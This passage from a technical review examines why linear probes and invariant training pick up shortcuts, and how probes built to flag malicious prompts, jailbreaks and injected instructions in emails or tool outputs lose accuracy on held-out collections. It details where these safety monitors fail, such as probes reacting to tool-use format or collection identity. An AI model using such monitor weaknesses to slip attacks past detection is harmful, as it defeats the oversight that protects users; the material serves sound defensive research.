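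They also list conditions under which fast methods work. The condition that best fits the stable-correlation filter is that concept features and shortcuts are uncorrelated within each environment. Each feature's relation to the label can then be examined separately without distortion from the other features.

That condition is hard to meet for the shortcuts that matter most, because two features that both predict the label usually predict each other. For example, if a purpose feature correlates with the label at 0.45, a format feature correlates with it at 0.80, and the two are independent among prompts with the same label, they correlate with each other at 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. A developer could remove this correlation by collecting equal numbers of malicious emails, benign emails, malicious role-plays and benign role-plays, but format would then no longer predict the label and the filter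 would have nothing to remove.

Activations probably break several other assumptions behind the positive results:

- The model treats the label and the activations as jointly Gaussian. A probe's label has two values, and an SAE feature is zero on most inputs.
- It gives the concept features the same distribution in every environment. This fails when collections differ in their share of malicious prompts or in the kinds of attack they contain.
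- It puts the concept and the shortcuts at right angles, unlike the example in which Marks and Tegmark show one feature interfering with another.
- It lets environments differ only in how the shortcuts respond to the label, while real collections also differ in topic and style for unrelated reasons.

Some of these departures could help. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a change in the noise level let a regression identify X₂ as a shortcut, although X₂'s correlation with Y hardly changed. But the stable-shortcut counterexample holds beyond the Gaussian model, for any noise distribution and any angle, provided the collections share the same joint distribution of features and label.

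### Shortcuts that vary separately but not together

Full rank matters because shortcuts that vary can combine into one that doesn't. Suppose there are two collections and two shortcuts, role-play format and urgent wording. Format has μ = 3 in A and 1 in B, and urgency has μ = 1 in A and 2 in B. With noise of variance 1, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.71 for format, and 0.71 and 0.89 for urgency. A range rule with a limit of 0.1 drops both. But

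format + 2 × urgency = 5Y + noise

in both collections, because 3 + 2 × 1 and 1 + 2 × 2 both equal 5. The mixture's correlation with the label is 0.91 in each, well above the 0.71 of the purpose feature. If one neuron carries the mixture, the filter keeps it. In a new collection where μ is 1 for format and −1 for urgency, the mixture becomes −Y + noise, and a probe that relies on it ranks prompts backwards.

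Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this pattern is general. In their model, the concept features and the shortcuts each equal a multiple of the label plus noise, and only the shortcuts' multiples vary between environments. If there are no more environments than shortcut dimensions, and the environments' lists of shortcut multiples are linearly independent, some mixture of shortcuts looks invariant. Adding this mixture to the concept features gives a lower error than the best predictor using the concept alone, so invariant risk minimization prefers the predictor that includes it. With more environments than shortcut dimensions, an invariant predictor can use only the concept features, apart from degenerate cases. In the example, adding the new collection to the training data would stop the mixture from looking invariant.

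This success depends on activations being a linear function of the concept and the shortcuts. For non-linear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data and incurs almost no penalty. In environments far from the training environments, however, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and it can be wrong about 97% of the time when the shortcuts reverse strongly enough.

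The practical form of invariant risk minimization can fail even when the environments are sufficient to determine which predictors are invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces the coloured-digit problem to two inputs, the digit's shape and its colour. Shape disagrees with the label 10 per cent of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees 20 per cent of the time in one environment and 25 per cent in another. Any two such environments are sufficient in principle, and the best invariant predictor uses only shape.

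The practical objective relies on the rescaling penalty, which is a weaker check. A second predictor that also uses colour passes this check and has a lower training error, so the method picks it. In a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, its squared error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the shape-only predictor. The method still picks it no matter how many environments are added in which colour disagrees less than 28 per cent of the time.

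Sampling error causes the opposite problem. In a related example, shape disagrees with the label exactly 25 per cent of the time in each of three environments, and the method finds the right predictor. If the rates are instead 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 per cent, as they might be in a finite sample, the strict version of the linear objective yields only a predictor that always outputs zero.

### What counts as spurious in language

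Researchers who say a filter removes "spurious" correlations may disagree about which correlations are spurious. In statistics, the term conventionally means a correlation that arises from coincidence or a common cause, without one variable causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, find that machine-learning researchers often judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it helps with the task or conflicts with a broader goal. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because a feature that the label causes is correlated with the label for a genuine reason.

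If malicious purpose leads attackers to add a backstory, which makes the prompt longer, then length is an effect of malice, and its correlation with malice is not spurious in the causal sense. Length is still a shortcut, because a prompt can be long without being malicious, and even a complete causal explanation of the correlation would not change that.

Gardner and colleagues argue that in complex language tasks no single feature should carry information about the label, because meaning comes from how words combine. They call a task with this property a competency problem. For example, "amazing" also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader would not judge a review from that word alone. By this standard, a filter that keeps words with stable correlations to the label keeps the wrong ones, since "amazing" probably correlates with praise in every ordinary collection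 of reviews.

Models do pick up such associations. In tests on SNLI, a standard inference dataset, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words as input. Words strongly associated with a class raised the model's probability for that class by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly associated words did. It is less clear how their standard applies to activations, because they concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and a feature in a late layer could already represent a combination of words.

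Eisenstein objects that the standard treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment of a review unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Whether a feature predicts the label doesn't determine whether changing the feature would change the label, or vice versa. Suppose 75 per cent of pizza reviews are positive and 75 per cent of sushi reviews are negative. Then "pizza" predicts the label although it has no effect on it. If the proportions are the same in every collection, a stability filter will keep "pizza".

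The reverse can happen with negation. Suppose "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, as are "great" and "disappointing". Neither the verb nor the adjective correlates with sentiment in any collection, so the filter drops both, even though changing either one reverses the meaning of the sentence. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can usefully define spuriousness without knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that features like these, which the label does depend on, are more common in language tasks than features it doesn't depend on.

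Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the predictor instead. Its output should stay the same when some irrelevant aspect of the input, Z, changes and everything else stays fixed. Since nobody observes the same prompt in both versions, they derive conditions that ordinary data can check, and the right condition depends on what causes what:

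- If the label causes the text, as when someone with a malicious purpose writes a prompt, the score must be independent of Z among prompts with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a prompt and judges it, and a common cause links Z to the label, the score must be independent of Z over all prompts.

Suppose that 80 per cent of role-plays and 20 per cent of emails are malicious, and that a perfect probe scores every malicious prompt 1 and every harmless one 0. The probe meets the condition for a label that causes the text, because malicious prompts get the same score in role-plays as in emails, and so do harmless ones. It fails the other condition, because its average score is 0.8 across all role-plays and 0.2 across all emails. A developer who enforced that second condition would make a good probe worse.

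Either account is plausible for malicious prompts, and Eisenstein notes that researchers can often frame the same task both ways. A stable-correlation filter with balanced classes is closer to the condition for a label that causes the text, because it checks whether a feature separates the two classes equally well in every collection. Veitch and colleagues stress that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, which they attribute to the limits of observational data. Their guarantee about new domains also covers only changes that leave the proportion of each label the same.

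### Rejecting a feature is easier than confirming one

The filter can still rule out features even if the environments don't expose every shortcut. If the concept's relation to the label is the same everywhere, then a feature whose relation to the label clearly changes is not a faithful measure of the concept. One well-chosen collection of environments can be enough to show this. In the cow and camel photographs from Gu and colleagues, the relation between background and species differs between two environments, which is already evidence against background as a measure of species.

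The strength of a rejection depends on the rule behind it. A rejection by the range rule is weak evidence until the developer has corrected for different base rates, and balancing the classes may not be enough when collections differ in other ways. *When More is Less* (2023) combined data from hospitals with different rates of disease and found that equalising the rates often, but not always, improved predictions for the worst-served group.

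A reversal of sign is much stronger evidence than a change in size, because the share of malicious prompts can change the size of a correlation but not its sign. If role-play format correlates with malice at 0.80 in one large collection and −0.60 in another, different base rates cannot explain the reversal. But a correlation of −0.03 in a collection of 546 prompts could easily be chance, and the developer should also check that both collections use "malicious" in the same sense.

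Even a sound rejection rules out only using the feature by itself as a measure of the concept. Like the neurons that mixed purpose with format, a rejected feature may still contain information about the concept that the probe needs.

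## Tests in which the shortcut is planted

Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in an ordinary prompt collection, so nobody can tell whether a filter removed them all. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They pick a cue unrelated to the concept, such as a particular word, and insert it so that it agrees with the label in, say, 90 per cent of the training examples. They then test the classifier on examples where the cue is absent, unrelated to the label, or reversed so that it always indicates the wrong class. If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 81 per cent to 12 per cent when the cue is reversed, the classifier was relying on the cue. The experimenters can also vary the cue's strength to find the point at which a method fails.

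### Why a probe takes a shortcut it does not need

A probe is likely to use a shortcut that corrects errors left by the concept's own features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may also use other features when the concept's features classify every training example correctly.

The proof is about the max-margin classifier, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a weight penalty approaches the same direction if a linear boundary can separate the classes and training runs long enough. Suppose each prompt has two coordinates, purpose and format. Purpose is positive for malicious prompts and larger for blatant ones. Format is +1 for a role-play and −1 for an email. The training data contains four kinds of prompt.

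| Prompt | (purpose, format) | Distance from boundary, purpose only | Distance, purpose + format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline malicious role-play | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Borderline benign email | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Blatantly malicious email | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Clearly benign role-play | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses purpose alone classifies all four prompts correctly, but the borderline prompts are only 1 unit from the boundary. Tilting the boundary to use format as well moves them out to 1.41 and brings the clear cases in from 3 to 1.41. This increases the distance to the nearest prompt, so the max-margin probe gives format as much weight as purpose, with no gain in accuracy. A new borderline malicious email at (1, −1) therefore scores exactly zero, and the probe would classify it as benign if its purpose were any less clearly malicious.

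If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, format is uncorrelated with the label overall. It predicts the label only among the borderline prompts, but that is enough for the probe to use it. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe will use other features if they separate the classes among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. When the concept takes up a single dimension, they prove that this condition is also necessary. So balancing a collection overall does not rule out a shortcut among its hardest cases.

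Deleting a tilted probe's direction is also an unreliable way to test whether the model uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues planted a length shortcut by lengthening sentences that contained a number word. They started with a classifier that detected number words and ignored length, then repeatedly trained a probe for length and deleted the direction it found. Although the classifier did not use length, its accuracy eventually fell to chance (50 per cent) at every strength of correlation they tried between length and number words, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

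Another reason probes rely on shortcuts is scale. If a shortcut moves the activations five times as far as the concept does, the probe needs only a fifth of the weight to get the same effect on its score, and a penalty on squared weights is only a twenty-fifth as large. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a planted feature five times the size of the concept feature. The planted feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in training and 50 per cent of the time in the test. Ordinary logistic regression relied on this shortcut and used irrelevant noise features to memorise the training examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label.

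Holstege and colleagues' remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It requires no knowledge of the shortcut. With fewer noise features than training examples, whitening brought test accuracy close to perfect. They also derive a formula for large samples with more noise features than examples. At their settings, the concept contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the shortcut about 0.02. But the two contributions become equal as the agreement between shortcut and label approaches 100 per cent, because whitening removes only the advantage a feature gets from being larger.

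### Which of two features a probe learns

Perfect agreement is realistic because many collections have only one label. A 2026 experiment tested it with 37 features of text, including language, tone, lying and harmful advice. Each pair of features defined a grid of four cells. For language and code, the cells were Spanish code, English prose, Spanish prose and English code. A classifier trained to tell Spanish code from English prose was tested on the other two cells, where it had to follow either language or code. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 gave usable grids.

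The results were consistent enough for the experimenters to give each feature a strength, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature wins and by how much. For pairs left out of the fitting, the strengths predicted the winner correctly 96.5 per cent of the time for probes and 92.4 per cent for fine-tuned models, in which training changes the language model itself.

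For probes, strength is roughly how far a feature moves the average activation, and a short calculation explains why. Let u be the difference in average activation between Spanish and English passages, and v the difference between code and prose. The two training classes differ by u + v, so a difference-of-means probe has w = u + v. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies on average at (u − v)/2, and its score is

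(u − v)·(u + v)/2 = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/2

If u has length 3 and v has length 2, the score is 2.5 and the probe classifies Spanish prose with the Spanish code. The angle between u and v doesn't affect the score because the cross terms cancel.

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (writing "3" for "e", for example), which affect almost every word. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for safety probes, because a shortcut in the training data will often be stronger than the concept. The ranking may be partly because these probes averaged activations over the whole passage, which favours features that are present throughout. The main experiments used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but the ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models of up to 32 billion parameters.

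The size of the average activation difference predicted the preferences of fine-tuned models less well than those of probes, with a rank correlation of 0.63 when activations were averaged over the passage and 0.85 when they were taken at the final token of the prompt. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it but barely moved the passage-averaged probe. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a lie, shifted fine-tuned models by about 3.7 units of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a classifier gives to a class) and probes by about 0.2. Clear wins were often by 5 to 20 units, and the extra intensity changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests.

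More varied data helped more. When the experimenters added a third cell, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier got the remaining cell right in 69 per cent of cases. It failed mostly on safety behaviours such as lying, where the strength gap was largest. The experimenters left most of the execution to AI agents and did not review the code in detail. They put the chance that the overall story was correct at about 80 per cent, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong.

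### Invariant training against a reversed shortcut

A third cell gives the classifier examples where concept and shortcut disagree. Invariant risk minimization is meant to work with less, requiring only two environments in which the shortcut helps by different amounts. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it by training a linear classifier, effectively a linear probe, on the averaged activations of a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model. Invariant and ordinary training adjusted the same weights and differed only in the objective.

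The researchers used three tasks: telling helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sorting news into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways.

- **Label-generated feature.** The label determines the cue. In the book reviews, they inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, and never in the test.
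- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the cue. The inserted word misreported the hidden variable 1 per cent of the time in one environment, 10 per cent in the other, and always in the test.
- **Selection bias.** The cue is already in the text, and the choice of examples creates the correlation. For instance, they kept mostly long romances and short thrillers for training (70 and 90 per cent), and tested only on short romances and long thrillers.

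The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary training and then for invariant risk minimization.

| Cause of the correlation | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

The method helped in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new examples where the shortcut still held, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points because it ignored the shortcut.

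These settings also suggest how a stable-correlation filter would perform. In the two-class tasks with a label-generated cue, a feature that recorded the inserted word would correlate with the label at 0.4 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. A range rule would drop this feature and a sign rule would keep it, as with the cow and camel backgrounds, but here the feature's correlation with the label would be −1 in the test environment.

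The confounding results deserve less trust than the others. When Grunenwald and colleagues searched for the best strength of the invariance penalty, ordinary training beat every version of invariant risk minimization in all 12 confounding comparisons. On news topics without label noise, for example, ordinary training scored 87.5 per cent, against 82.9 for the penalty they adopted. They describe the invariant method as ahead throughout the search and don't explain the conflict. They also chose the penalty by its accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer working with natural data would not have.

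As the stable-shortcut counterexample implies, the method reduces to ordinary training if the shortcut is equally strong in both training environments. It also fails if the hidden variable's effect on the label changes between environments, because then there is no stable relationship to find.

Two further tests used less artificial cues. The first used biographies, in which gender is correlated with profession. Grunenwald and colleagues sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender 99 per cent of the time in one environment, 80 per cent in the other and never in the test set. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43 to 79 per cent. The cue was natural, but the researchers already knew what it was and used gender labels to build the environments.

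The penalty worked less well in the second test, which put Morgan Freeman's name into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones, in 5 per cent of the training data. With a strong penalty, the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 18.6 to 4.9 points. But this average combined a loss of 14.8 points on negative reviews with a gain of 5.1 points on positive ones, so the classifier had started to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a good review. Accuracy over all the test conditions also fell, from 73.9 to 70.4 per cent. A weak penalty kept accuracy at 74.5 per cent but left most of the classifier's sensitivity to names in place.

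### Environments too alike to expose a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues found that even a small difference in the shortcut's strength was often enough for the method to start working, although larger differences usually helped more. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) report a less encouraging simulation in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. It extends the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, to five causes and five effects, and each environment has its own noise level. The correct solution gives every cause a weight of 1 and every effect a weight of 0.

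One environment's noise level stayed at 0.2 while the other's was moved closer to it. The errors are average squared distances from the correct weights.

| Noise levels in the two environments | Error in the weights on causes | Error in the weights on effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

A model that ignored the causes completely would have an error of 1 in the first column, so the last result is worse than ignoring them. The results for the most different pair varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.84), so the difference between the first and second rows is uncertain. The difference between the second and third rows is much larger than the variation in either.

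Yoshida and Slavakis trace the problem to the penalty in the practical version of the method. They prove that, for a given set of features, a low enough training loss guarantees a small penalty. If the environments are so similar that a shortcut predicts well in all of them, the penalty is therefore small even for a model that uses the shortcut, and fails to rule it out. On the coloured-digit images, the penalty fell almost to zero by the end of training, while test accuracy stayed below that of their modified methods. Their best modification, which exaggerates the differences between environments, reduced the error on causes from 0.80 to 0.22 in the middle setting but only from 1.42 to 1.01 in the hardest.

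Sample size may explain some of the disagreement with the text experiments, which had about 35,000 to 51,000 examples in each training environment. Given Zhou and colleagues' sample-size results, a developer with only a few hundred prompts in a collection should not expect to exploit small differences.

### The angle between concept and shortcut

Another approach measures how close the shortcut is to the concept inside the model. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one probe for the concept and another for the shortcut on the same layer, then takes the absolute cosine similarity of their weights:

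|cos(w_c, w_s)| = |w_c·w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line. At 0.28, moving an activation along the shortcut probe's direction changes the concept score 28 per cent as much as moving it the same distance along the concept probe's direction.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. One planted shortcut put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When it affected 99 per cent of the training examples, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.2 to 49.0 per cent for Llama and from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent for Gemma. Another shortcut put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The shortcut probe detected the speaker label almost perfectly, but in the runs that tested a remedy, the final cosine was below 0.01, compared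 with 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals.

Penalizing the alignment between concept and shortcut during training improved accuracy on unaltered reviews by 10 points when the shortcut was capitals, but did not change it when the shortcut was the speaker label. The penalty also improved accuracy by 10 points on inference data with a natural shortcut, where sentences that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment". Singh concludes that a shortcut is harmful when it is aligned with the concept, and that a probe's ability to read the shortcut is not enough to make it harmful.

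This would be a convenient test, but the evidence for it is thin. During training, the cosines in Llama's later layers were similar for the speaker label and word overlap, at roughly 0.1 to 0.15, but the gap between accuracy with and without the shortcut was about 30 points for the speaker label and 15 for word overlap. The gains from the penalty were exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, across two tasks and two models, which is odd enough to justify a replication. The sentiment probes also fitted more than a thousand weights to sets of 100 examples.

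The cosine also leaves out how far the shortcut moves the activations, and that distance largely decided the winner in the experiment with 37 features. A shortcut at a wide angle to the concept can still change the score a lot if it moves the activations far enough. Even if these problems were solved, the measure would need a label for the shortcut on every example used to train the shortcut probe.

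### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Natural shortcuts are not labelled. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how much these shortcuts can affect probes, without identifying the shortcuts themselves. They trained probes for 148 objects, such as horses, on the activations of an image classifier. They then collected horse-free images that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate those from other horse-free images. They trained the second probe without any images of horses, but it could still detect horses. Averaged over all the objects, such probes were 74 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for the standard probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

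The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Shortcuts may not explain all of this, since an image wrongly flagged as a horse may show a cow, whose legs and coat resemble a horse's. But given this result, 81 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects the object itself.

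Some methods search for natural shortcuts in text. *UNMASK* (2026) starts with a list of candidate cues, each associated with a label, and looks at training examples that contain the cue but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to a test with rewritten examples. This first step can only assess cues on the list, and only if such counterexamples exist. For example, it can't assess role-play format if every role-play in the collection is malicious.

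Even with counterexamples, this kind of screen can identify the wrong cue. Role-plays are often long, address the model as "you" and mention fictional characters, so a classifier that relies on length will also seem to rely on role-play format. Inserting "moon" and "sun" avoids this problem because the inserted word is related to the rest of the text only through the label or the hidden variable. Matched prompts can also separate natural cues, but only those that someone has thought of.

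A method that removes a planted shortcut may do much less against natural ones. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on natural language inference in which invariant risk minimization had limited benefits when the environments were ordinary genres of text. It did better when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias. Prompt collections gathered from different sources are more like the genres than like these constructed environments.

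## Tests that leave out a whole prompt collection

Most developers don't know which shortcuts their collections contain, so they can't reverse one on purpose. But they can test a probe on prompts from a source not used to train it. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing does this with the collections they already have. With K collections, it works as follows:

1. Set one collection aside.
2. Train a probe on the other K − 1.
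3. Score every prompt in the collection set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other collections, then report results for each one and for all the held-out scores pooled together.

LODO produces K slightly different probes, but the developer will deploy another one, trained on all K collections. Strictly speaking, LODO therefore tests the training procedure rather than the finished probe.

Holding out a whole data source is standard in domain generalization, the study of how to train classifiers that work on data from new sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe choosing a method's settings by trying each setting with one domain held out at a time and keeping the one with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains. They point out that this assumes the training and test domains come from the same population of domains.

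They also compared nine training methods on seven image benchmarks, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Invariant risk minimization scored 66.0 per cent and ordinary training 67.0. On the coloured digits, the two methods tied at about 52 per cent when they chose settings using data from the training domains. Invariant risk minimization led by 70.2 to 58.5 only when they chose settings using data from the test domain, which a developer facing a new source would not have.

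### From 0.996 to 0.912

Fomin applied LODO to malicious-prompt probes. The benchmark has 105,034 prompts from 18 collections, and 47 per cent of the prompts are malicious. It covers direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary harmless prompts. The Gandalf collection has only 114 prompts and uses the same system prompt as the Mosscap collection, so Fomin merged the two for testing, which leaves 17 collections.

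The main probe is a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random and tests on each prompt once. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, it was 0.912. Probes on the other three models also had a lower AUROC under LODO.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
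|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

These gaps may be slightly too small, because Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by LODO accuracy. The LODO scores therefore have a milder form of the advantage that invariant risk minimization got from the test domain.

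Results vary widely between collections, which the averages don't show. Six collections have an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from collections used in training with accuracy on collections left out entirely. The figures are percentages for the Llama probe.

| Collection | Familiar source | New source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
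| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples of each collection, and deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps between the columns are uncertain. This doesn't apply to the large gaps, such as the rise in the false alarm rate on Enron from 0.8 to 17.4 per cent.

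Across the 17 collections, LODO accuracy ranges from 42.8 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6 per cent on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Accuracy on a single collection also varies with the model and layer. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detects 98.9 per cent of InjecAgent, where an attacker's instruction is in a tool's output, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detects none. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, accuracy for Llama is 63 per cent at layer 31 and 7 per cent at layer 19.

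Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin classified a prompt as malicious when its predicted probability exceeded 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. A developer could recover part of the loss by adjusting the threshold, but would need labelled prompts from the new source. Adjusting it would not solve the problem on BIPIA, where the AUROC is only 0.655.

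Single-class collections are not the only cause of the gap between cross-validation and LODO. The gap is still 12.5 points on the five mixed collections other than BIPIA. With BIPIA included, Fomin reports a gap of 41.1 points. If that figure refers to accuracy, it conflicts with the paper's own results. The main Llama probe averages 74 per cent on those six collections under LODO, so the gap could be at most 26 points.

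Wang and colleagues found similar drops in their malicious-prompt probes, which were more than 98 per cent accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 points on outside data. The problem also occurs outside safety. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their essays. Average agreement with human grades (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.587 on familiar collections and 0.379 on held-out ones. The probes' lead over a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Some of this drop may be due to language, since five of the nine collections were the only ones in their language.

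### How far collection identity alone can go

Fomin also trained a classifier to predict which of the 18 collections a prompt came from. It was right 96.6 per cent of the time on SAE features and 89.1 per cent of the time on the raw activations of layer 31. Guessing among 18 equally likely collections would be right 5.6 per cent of the time.

A classifier that used only the collection each prompt came from could score prompts by the malicious share of their collection, giving 1 to every AdvBench prompt, 0 to every Enron email and 0.30 to every SafeGuard prompt. Based on the published counts, it would have an AUROC of about 0.97 and an accuracy of about 90 per cent. The cross-validated score of 0.996 is therefore only a little higher than a probe could get from recognising collections.

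High accuracy at naming collections shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the probe uses it. A classifier can tell Enron emails from Python questions by their subject matter, so we should expect high accuracy even in a carefully built benchmark. The drop under LODO suggests that the probe makes some use of the shortcut.

### Reading a LODO score

AUROC can't be computed on a collection with only one class, so Fomin pooled the held-out scores from all 17 collections and computed a single AUROC. This compares scores from different probes, and those scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one probe scores a malicious prompt 0.9 and a benign one 0.6, while another probe scores a second malicious prompt 0.5 and a second benign one 0.1. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the second malicious prompt scores below the first benign one.

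In Fomin's data, only about 2 per cent of malicious-benign pairs come from the same collection, so the 0.912 almost entirely reflects how well the probe separates prompts from different sources, such as password attacks from Enron emails. A probe that had learned a general difference between attack datasets and everyday text would do well on this test, even if that difference was not malicious purpose.

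A follow-up with more collections shows how much results depend on the way AUROC is summarized. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) ran LODO on 29 collections with 168,440 prompts, but computed AUROC only on the seven collections that contain both classes. The linear probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.796 and an average of 0.814 within collections. For one non-linear probe, the figures were 0.747 and 0.844, so it ranked prompts fairly well within each collection, but its scores were on a different scale in each. The linear probe's pooled AUROC is lower than Fomin's 0.912, but it excludes the single-class collections, many of which are easy, so the difference doesn't show that extra training collections hurt.

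In the same study, the linear probe caught 100 per cent of the InjecAgent attacks when that collection was left out of training. But it also wrongly flagged 99.6 per cent of APIGen-MT and 92.7 per cent of xLAM, two collections of harmless tool use. The simplest explanation is that the probe reacts to the tool-use format. Fomin's original benchmark contained no harmless tool use, so the 98.9 per cent on InjecAgent looked like a success. LODO can't expose a rival label unless some collection separates it from the concept.

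Related collections also make LODO too lenient. When Fomin held out entire categories instead, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 per cent. The category has two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose activations are close together, so under ordinary LODO, training on one helps the probe classify the other. In the benign collections, 10.5 per cent of prompts are exact duplicates of prompts in another collection. But accuracy on LLMail, a set of email attacks, rose by 9.9 points when the other hidden-instruction collections were also left out of training.

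### Coefficient retention

LODO trains a new probe for each missing collection, so it also shows which weights depend on which collection. Fomin summarises this for each feature j as its coefficient retention:

r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the feature's weight in the probe trained on all collections, and w_j(−i) is its weight when collection i is left out. A value near 1 means no single collection is responsible for the weight. A value near 0 means the weight almost vanishes without one of the collections, and a negative value means it changes sign.

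Suppose a benchmark combines harmless business emails, forum prompts and prompts from professional testers. The forum and tester sets each contain both malicious and harmless prompts, and in both sets the malicious ones are longer.

| Feature | Full weight | Without emails | Without forum prompts | Without testers' prompts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious purpose | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
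| Email format | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.6 | 0.20 |
| Length | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the measure correctly flags email format. Length has the highest retention of the three because the length shortcut doesn't depend on any one source.

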